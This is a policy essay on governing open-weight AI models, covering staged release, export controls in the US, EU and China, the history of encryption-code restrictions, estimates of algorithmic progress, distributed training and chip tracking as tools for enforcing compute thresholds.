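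Staged release gives regulators an option between forbidding a release and allowing it. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes a process in which a developer gives access to more and more people while watching for harm, and releases the weights last, if at all. This would help with dangers that appear within a few months of ordinary use, but not with those that depend on retraining the model, because outsiders can't do that freely until they have the weights.

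Testing could also be a condition of an antitrust exemption, which American laboratories want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that, in return for the exemption, they be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

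### Websites, cloud companies and products

Once the weights are public, a government has to work through intermediaries. MacCarthy argues that bad actors would still need to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service like Amazon's, and that American law can reach both. This is wrong about determined bad actors, who can use BitTorrent and their own servers. Alibaba also runs a model-sharing website, ModelScope, which an American ban might not affect.

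His argument about everyone else is more convincing. A bank or a hospital would not use a model that its lawyers said was illegal, and few employees would know where to find one. Outlawing a dangerous model would therefore greatly reduce the number of people who used it, but the people the ban was aimed at could still get it.

Cloud companies have more power over large models, which few customers can run on hardware they own. Z.ai, for instance, offers its models through Amazon Web Services. Amazon could remove a banned model from its catalogue at once. It would be harder to stop a customer who rents bare servers and loads the weights privately, because Amazon may not know which model the customer is running.

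The last group is the businesses that put models into products. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source website-building system Drupal, suggests giving each party duties that match what it can control. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, websites for showing where a file came from and whether someone has altered it, product builders for what the model is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to drink-driving, where the law sets limits for drivers but can also punish a bar that serves someone who is visibly drunk.

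Product builders matter more as models become able to act. A model can write a command that deletes a company's database, but the command runs only if someone has connected the model to the database and given it permission. Liability gives that person a reason to require human approval first, but it gives no such reason to a hacker who wants the damage.

Governments can also restrict which models they buy and use themselves. In October 2026 two members of the House of Representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models. According to Zhou, it would also cover software built on those models. The Senate's defence bill has a similar section for the Department of Defense, which also covers models "substantially derived" from the banned ones by retraining, compression, merging or distillation. Enforcing that would require a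 way to tell what a model was made from. Comparing weights can identify retrained copies, but it would not work for a model trained only on another model's answers, because the two don't share weights.

### PGP, Bernstein and DeCSS

Governments have tried to stop people from publishing code before. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him.

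PGP's supporters also found a legal way to export the program. The rules restricted software on disks but not in books, so the supporters printed the source code and shipped the books overseas, where volunteers scanned the pages back in.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he first had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. A federal judge ruled that code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) credits this ruling with pushing President Clinton to move most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list in November 1996.

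In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also sided with Bernstein. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never did, so the case left no binding appeals court ruling. Lawfare, a website on national security law, says the government settled and let him post his code. SAN says the case ended on a technicality after regulators had loosened the rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. By then the government had largely given up restricting the publication of encryption code. Since January 2000, it had allowed people to post encryption source code as long as they notified the authorities.

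The DeCSS case went the other way. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and others released DeCSS, a small program for unscrambling DVDs. Film studios sued the American magazine *2600*, which had posted the program, and won a court order banning it from doing so. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that the code was speech but upheld the ban because it targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Protesters put the code on T-shirts and turned it into poetry, and anyone who wanted DeCSS could still find it. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

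Neither set of restrictions stopped individuals from sharing code, but both affected companies. For years American software makers sold foreign customers browsers with deliberately weak encryption. 321 Studios, which sold a program for copying DVDs, closed in 2004 after losing to the film studios in court. A ban on a published model would probably also constrain businesses but not individuals.

The comparison with PGP is much weaker before a model's weights are published. Zimmermann could write PGP alone, and anyone with the skill could write a similar program from a published description of the method, so stopping him would have achieved little. Nobody can recreate Kimi K3 from a description alone, because training it took a great deal of computing power. Moonshot depends on chips it rents abroad, and one of The Business Times' sources said that the capacity available in China could not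 replace them.

Weights are also far too large to print on paper, as encryption code once was. At one character per weight and 5,000 characters a page, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill 320 million pages. So although the history of encryption is good evidence that governments can't recall weights once they are published, it is poor evidence that they can't prevent publication.

### Are weights speech?

No American court has settled whether the First Amendment covers weights. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as those rules did. In comments to the NTIA, the Abundance Institute compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly, and concluded that people have a protected interest in publishing weights.

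The court in *Junger* protected source code because people can read it. That reason applies less to weights, because no one can learn much by reading them, while a programmer can learn a method from code. SAN also notes that courts have protected code only in narrow circumstances, when its expressive value outweighs its function. On this reasoning, a paper explaining how DeepSeek trains its models would have strong protection, and the weights would have much less.

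Even if weights are speech, the DeCSS ruling suggests that a government could restrict them because of what they do. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide. This is sensible because a court could otherwise strike the system down after companies had spent years adapting to it. Such protections are typically narrow criteria, a deadline for the regulator's decision and a quick appeal to a judge.

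### What the law covers now

American export rules don't apply to most software that is already public. Harvard Law Review traces this exclusion, in section 734.7 of the regulations, to First Amendment values of free access to information. As a result, the government could require a developer to get a licence before selling a model's weights to one foreign company, but the developer could release them to the whole world without one.

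In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first export control on weights, ECCN 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would have reason to steal them. Each new open model could therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered. The control ended with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and was never really tested.

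The US government can do much more to restrict a closed model than an open-weight one, as it showed in 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone for 18 days. The legal basis was doubtful, since neither the statute nor the regulations establish that using a model on someone else's server is an export, as Harvard Law Review points out. But the order did cut off access to the models. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, people all over the world could have kept running them.

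The European Union's AI Act has binding rules that apply to open models. It excuses developers who publish a model under a free licence from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not the weights are open.

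DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the earlier estimate, close enough to the threshold that later training rounds could push the total over it. The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10²⁵, exceed the threshold.

The Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, a recall order could only end official distribution in Europe. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more realistic. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the businesses that will use the models.

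### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American officials spent much of 2026 deciding what to do about Chinese open models. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July the White House favoured banning particular models over a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

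Late that month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Zhou found that by mid-October it had not listed the developers of Chinese open models. A listing would not have directly affected their published models anyway, because it restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it.

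China went further. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce published a draft list of 40 technologies to control, 23 of them related to AI. Some would need an export licence and others could not be exported at all. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a licence would be needed to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three tests:

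- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models did, among them Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The third test could cover almost anything, because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the controls apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked.

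China's draft export controls may not restrict open release much. They exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source AI. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says a company could go ahead with an export once it had registered it. But an analyst quoted in Shivam's (2026) *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. The government would at least learn of releases in advance through registration, and officials could later make approval less automatic.

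The exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to publish quickly. ChinaTalk points out that the rules would not cover a model released before they become final. The consultation ended on 15 November, and the rules were still a draft on 17 November. By then, the ministry had started requiring companies to register exports of everything on the list.

### Arguments for and against restricting releases

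One argument for open weights is that they let people outside the big laboratories study how a model works, test it for bias and try to make it safer, which is difficult through an API. The NTIA warns that restrictions could slow this kind of safety research. Open weights also help defenders, because a security team can adapt a model and run it on its own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

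Another argument for releasing weights is that it increases competition. When weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model, which the Manhattan Institute notes pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. Just Security, a law and policy website, adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model and can't all depend on expensive closed ones.

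Supporters also worry about concentrated power. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) in July, more than 230 companies and organisations say that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The June shutdown is better evidence for this than anything in the letter. Businesses that used Mythos 5 or Fable 5 lost access for 18 days because of a dispute that did not involve them, and R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the government had in effect found a kill switch.

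Many of the signatories have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The Decoder relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, whose low prices hurt both companies. OpenAI signed the letter nonetheless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied supporting a ban on open weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

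The main argument for restriction is that a mistake would be permanent. No later law can undo the release of a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. MacCarthy describes a test in which a researcher at CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but its answer would be useful only if it were correct and went beyond what textbooks contain. The evidence on hacking is more direct. According to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

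In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open model made catastrophic harm much easier, though he expected one eventually would. He would block a release only if there were clear evidence that the model would make such harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. This is a high bar for acting on a risk that can't be reversed. Clear evidence may only arrive after someone has used the model to cause harm, when it is too late to block the release. A regulator could instead block a release based on strong test results.

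Any rule aimed at large models would also not prevent some serious abuse. The NTIA notes that people make sexual images of children with open models far smaller than the ones under debate.

### Would a ban just move releases abroad?

Governments most often hear the objection that if one country bans open releases, developers elsewhere will continue them. This objection is strong against an American ban because most of the leading open models are already Chinese. One Just Security article argues that ending American releases would probably not slow China down and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. Another adds that export controls would end open access for everyone by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would still do little about domestic misuse.

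MacCarthy accepts that the difficulty lies with facilities and companies outside American jurisdiction. He proposes requiring safety tests for any model sold in the United States, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic. The United States would use that requirement as leverage to get China's cooperation on a few specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Access to the American market matters more to a company like Z.ai, which sells through American cloud services, than to a developer that gives its model away and earns little abroad.

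China is now drafting its own controls, which weakens the objection that a ban would move releases abroad, since people who make it usually mean to China. Its ministry cites some of the same risks as American officials, including attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state groups. It also wants to protect Chinese technology from foreign rivals, and the draft's automatic licences suggest that it still sees open models as a way to win users. So Beijing might agree not to release the weights of a model that can design a virus, but it would have little reason to hold back one that was merely better than its American competitors.

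An agreement on the dangerous cases would cover 16 of the 17 companies. The exception, Mistral, is already subject to the EU's rules. The agreement would work only as long as training a dangerous model remained too expensive for anyone else.

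## How algorithms spread and reduce the hardware needed

Training a model of a given ability takes less hardware every year, because developers find better methods and learn about each other's. An agreement that relies on training needing a lot of hardware will therefore weaken over time, even if every AI chip stays where it should be.

### How methods reach rivals

Many methods spread because their inventors publish them, which lets other companies use them without stealing anything or hiring anyone. One example is Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek used to train V4. The programmer Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in public in late 2024, while competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and described it in a blog post that December. In February 2025 Moonshot AI published a paper reporting that Muon needed about half as much compute as the usual optimizer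 to train larger models. By July, Moonshot had trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a modified version, and its rival Z.ai had used Muon for GLM-4.5. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, 16 months after the blog post.

An open-weight release also reveals the model's architecture, because software can't run the model without a specification of how its parts fit together. Other developers can study and copy the design. They learn much less about the training data, which the model file doesn't contain.

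Staff carry methods with them when they change jobs. In July 2025, for example, Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how governments could restrict dangerous research. They could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is conceivable because few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and states might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Interviews would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

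### How long secrets last

Leading laboratories now publish little about how they train their best models, but rivals have often matched their results fairly soon. OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on many tests, and published its method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that R1's quick arrival is less surprising if training methods improve several-fold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

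GPT-4 kept its lead over open models for longer. OpenAI released it in March 2023 without describing its architecture, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the original version by July 2024, 16 months later. Both intervals show how long the results stayed exclusive. A method could stay secret for longer, because a rival may reach the same result in another way.

Some companies seem to have lasting advantages. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated that, after allowing for general progress, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

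Microsoft's 60-fold figure probably overstates how much better its methods were, because its small Phi models learned partly from text written by other models, and the usual count of training compute leaves out those other models. The study also treats each company's advantage as constant, so it can't show how long a secret lasts.

### Distillation

Distillation usually means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer with access to the stronger model's internal scores can also train the new model to match the probability assigned to every possible next token, which is more informative than the answer alone.

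The savings can be large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much compute to train.

That 3% doesn't include the computing power used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to catch up with an existing model, but it doesn't generally let a developer overtake the best model with the same amount. Someone still has to do the larger training run first. The developer of a closed model can then ban customers who collect its answers for distillation, but anyone with an open-weight model can generate answers on their own hardware.

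### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by asking how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same level of performance. If a new method needs a third as much, it has tripled "effective compute":

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

"Algorithmic progress" usually includes gains from better training data, so the name is slightly misleading. Epoch AI argues that better data may account for most of that progress.

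The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods make each parameter and token more effective every year, and estimated the yearly gain from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, usually rounded to three.

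Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then assumed:

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much ability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, this factor is about six.

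This result depends heavily on *k*, which the researchers estimated from only 12 models in three of Meta's Llama families. The first two families gave annual falls by factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gave a factor of 20. The full range was from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The third estimate, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the first model to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. A line fitted through those models gives the rate of progress. The median rate across the scores was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was 57, which MIRI rounds to 60.

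| Estimate | Models covered | What it measures | Annual fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Main training run only | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, excluding distilled ones | Mostly the main training run | About 6 times, range 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (2025) | 2023–2025, including distilled models | Cost of catching up with an earlier model | 16 to 60 times |

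The first estimate is less precise than it first appeared. Its original 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, but the published conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of between about 1.5 and 64 each year, a range that includes both of the other central estimates.

### Why the estimates differ

The main difference is between progress at the frontier and catching up. Developers who are catching up can distil an existing model and copy published methods, and knowing that the goal is achievable helps them decide what to try. The 2024 study left out improvements made after the main training run, such as the training that teaches a model to reason at length. Its data also end before reasoning models became common.

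The full MIRI analysis illustrates catch-up with two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on most tests, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year. But the newer model cost more to use because it generated many more tokens while reasoning, so some of the compute saved in training was needed to run the model instead.

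A few unusual models can distort this kind of estimate. In MIRI's main analysis, the estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000. For one score, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach it, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16.

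Developers may also tune newer models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. One critic of MIRI's method nevertheless predicted that the compute needed for a particular score would fall about 13-fold in a year, but warned that this drop would overstate real progress.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance target. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an easy target makes better methods look less important, because older models can reach it with a little more compute. A hard target makes them look more important, because an older method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, if it could at all. The choice of models can also matter a lot. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the least compute that a major developer needed to reach a fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. With smaller developers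 included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Falling prices reflect cheaper hardware and competition as well as better algorithms, so they don't by themselves support the highest estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites prices for a fixed level of ability falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. After adjusting for hardware, it finds that the part due to algorithms is close to the 2024 estimate. Two of the three figures collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are also about three times a year, and the third is a guess of about four by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

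A single rate may not describe algorithmic progress well, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to much larger runs, the study attributed 88% of the total gain to adopting the transformer and choosing a better balance between model size and training data.

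This would reassure a monitoring body, since an evader with a small cluster would benefit less from new methods than a company with a large one. But the experiments only went up to 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for efficiency estimates at several scales to settle the question.

The catch-up rate matters most to a monitoring body, because someone evading an agreement can use other people's methods and a stronger model's answers. Three times a year is therefore probably too slow a rate for planning. Of MIRI's two figures, 16 is the safer guide, because a few unusual models affect it less. The MIRI analysis's final estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, while Epoch AI's article gives a guess of 10, with an interval from 2 to 50.

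### What happens to a threshold

Suppose that a capability takes C₀ operations to train today and that the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it will take:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If C₀ is 10²⁵ operations, about the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run, the estimates have these consequences:

| Annual improvement (g) | Time until 10²⁴ is enough | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed to do that in 30 days |
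|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | About 430 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²³ | About 110 |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²² | About 15 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ | About 1 |

The last column assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second from each H100. Today the same run would take about 3,900 H100s. The bottom two rows show how much the hardware needed depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers can't yet measure well. They aren't reliable forecasts, because MIRI's figures come from only about two years of data and progress that fast may not continue.

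A monitoring body that wanted to prevent this capability from spreading would have to keep lowering its threshold. With annual reviews, each new threshold would also have to allow for a year of expected progress. If the computation needed falls 16-fold in a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations at the time of the review would require a threshold of about 6 × 10²³. Lowering the threshold gives inspectors more sites to monitor, including small ones, which are the hardest to find.

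Barnett expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would require limits on training and some restrictions on research. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. In the United States, those research restrictions could conflict with the First Amendment.

The usual reply is that the best models keep needing more compute. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If that continued, the largest runs would use 16 times as much compute in two years. The leading models would then still need large data centres, which inspectors could still watch.

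Mertens and colleagues provide some support for this reply, attributing 80–90% of the performance of the best models in their data to training compute. Their estimate that this compute rose nearly 5,000-fold is uncertain because it depends on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published. Epoch AI observes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that performance is less closely tied to it than before.

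The reply is stronger if the threshold is meant to stop a rival from taking the lead, because it then matters little that the rival can train a two-year-old model on 430 chips. It is weaker if the threshold is meant to keep a particular weapon design out of reach, since the old model is just as dangerous as it was when only a large company could train it. A body with both aims would need one threshold that rose with the frontier and another that fell as training methods improved.

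### Training across distant sites

Someone who wanted to avoid notice could also spread a training run over several small sites, but ordinary training methods make this difficult. As *Agora* (2026) explains, developers often split a batch of text between several copies of the model, and all the copies have to exchange updates after every step before any can continue.

For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of updates at 16 bits each comes to 144 GB. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes, and training takes many thousands of steps. Chips inside a data centre avoid this problem because they have much faster links.

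Methods such as DiLoCo reduce traffic between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Combining results once every 100 steps, instead of after every step, would cut the data sent to a hundredth. Developers can also compress the updates. Signals often take 20 milliseconds or more to travel between regions, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), but this delay matters much less when the sites communicate less often.

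The largest well-documented training run over the public internet appears to be the one in *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on computers that anyone could contribute. The earlier INTELLECT-1 project trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and accepted only approved participants. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a smaller test that trained a two-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate Nvidia L40S cards.

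These runs still use much less compute than the leading models' training runs. Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations. If Covenant-72B had trained on twice as many tokens as INTELLECT-1, it would have taken about 9 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the compute in V4-Pro's main run.

It is unclear how much efficiency developers lose by spreading out a training run. Covenant-72B performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, but those models used different data and amounts of training, so comparing them doesn't show how much efficiency was lost. In the L40S study, models with seven and nine billion parameters matched centrally trained ones that used similar data and compute. This suggests that the loss is small at that size, but nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model.

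*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between volunteers pooling their computers and a single organisation linking several clusters. The second approach is more useful to a government or company that wants to evade an agreement, because the organisation can choose the sites and install fast private connections between them.

Commercial developers have good reasons to keep building large data centres, since training in one place is simpler. But Scher and Thiergart point out that an agreement forbidding large training runs would give anyone who still wanted to do one a reason to spread it across several sites. A run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days would need four sites with about 1,000 H100s each, and each site would be hard to tell from a hotel in satellite images. If the chips ran 20% slower, adding a fifth site would make up for it.

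The organisation would still need about 4,000 chips, and a chip registry could reveal that they were missing whether they were in one building or four. Kryś and colleagues also conclude that export controls remain relevant.

Renting makes evasion easier. Ansari describes "compute structuring", in which a customer splits a run between cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. People do the same with bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Cloud companies would have to pool their customer records to detect a split run, and even that would fail if the customer used several shell companies.

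Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. This could work against methods that require every site to hold a complete copy of the model. But the method in the L40S study aims to reduce the memory each chip needs, so a limit that works today might not work for long. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic of a distributed run, though a skilled adversary might disguise it.

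The most sceptical view Ansari cites comes from Mueller, a researcher who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of all such computing. This is an overstatement as long as training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips from a few factories. It would be much closer to the truth if ordinary computers could do the same work.

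### Are compute thresholds still useful?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform older ones many times their size, and developers can improve a model after its main training run in ways that barely affect the compute total. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute, so any fixed threshold is partly arbitrary. If governments use thresholds anyway, Hooker recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

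Later evidence supports much of this. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Two models just below a compute threshold could therefore differ greatly in ability. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, which doesn't count towards its training compute.

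In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, but can test its abilities only once there is a model to test. Regulators can use the estimate to decide which models to examine, then base any restrictions on the results. Scher and Thiergart also treat compute as a stand-in. They think an ideal agreement might require developers to show that a system is safe, but the science of doing so is still immature.

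Barnett has a partial answer to the problem of longer reasoning. A model that needs a great deal of computing power to reason its way to dangerous abilities may have to run on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Monitoring those clusters wouldn't help with a model that could do harm after a few hours on a small server.

Using the threshold as a filter works well for harmless models above it, because tests can clear them, but does little about dangerous models below it, which nobody is required to test. Regulators could lower the threshold for especially dangerous subjects, as the 2023 US executive order did for biology, or test a sample of smaller models each year to check whether the threshold is still right.

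## What chip tracking can control once a model is public

Chip tracking works best against activities that need many chips. Training a leading model or serving one to millions of people takes thousands of chips, while running one downloaded copy may take only eight.

### Training, serving and running one copy

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels the figure speculative. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the training would take about 8,500 H100s three months. Training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 750 H100s the same time.

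Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so it needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose a service runs the model for ten million customers who each use 100,000 tokens a day, and each H100 performs only 10¹⁴ useful operations per second because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The service would then need about 11,000 H100s, plus extra for busy hours.

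Chips that run a model for customers don't need the fast connections to one another that chips in a training run do, because each server can answer its own customers. An operator could therefore spread a hidden service across hundreds of ordinary buildings, though a registry might still show that 11,000 chips were missing.

One customer's 100,000 tokens would take a single H100 less than two minutes at that speed. But the whole model has to be in memory before it can answer anything, so the number of chips needed to run one copy depends mostly on how much memory each chip has.

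### What fits in one server

A model with a trillion weights at four bits each takes up 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so it can hold the model and have 140 GB left for the text the model is working on. Outsiders can reliably find a data centre only if it has more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1,250 such servers.

Eight chips are also below the 16-chip threshold for monitoring in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The next strictest threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s at the training speed assumed above.

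Amazon Ergo is a close match for the trillion-weight example. Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, lists it with 1.1 trillion parameters. Here is what it and four other open-weight models would need:

| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 20 |
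| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | More than 800 GB | At least 11 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB at four bits | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB at four bits | 2 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB at four bits | 1, or a good gaming card |

The two largest models don't fit in the example server, and running Kimi K3 on H100s would take more than the 16 chips allowed. But the limit is based on chips' speed and doesn't account for their memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has 144 GB of memory and about half the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them could hold K3 with memory left over and would count as only about eight H100-equivalents. A treaty that aimed to restrict running models as well as training them would have to limit memory too.

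Qwen 3.8-27B runs on a personal computer whose graphics card would not be included in a registry of AI chips. It is much weaker than the leading models, scoring 20 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. This gap may not protect anyone for long. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

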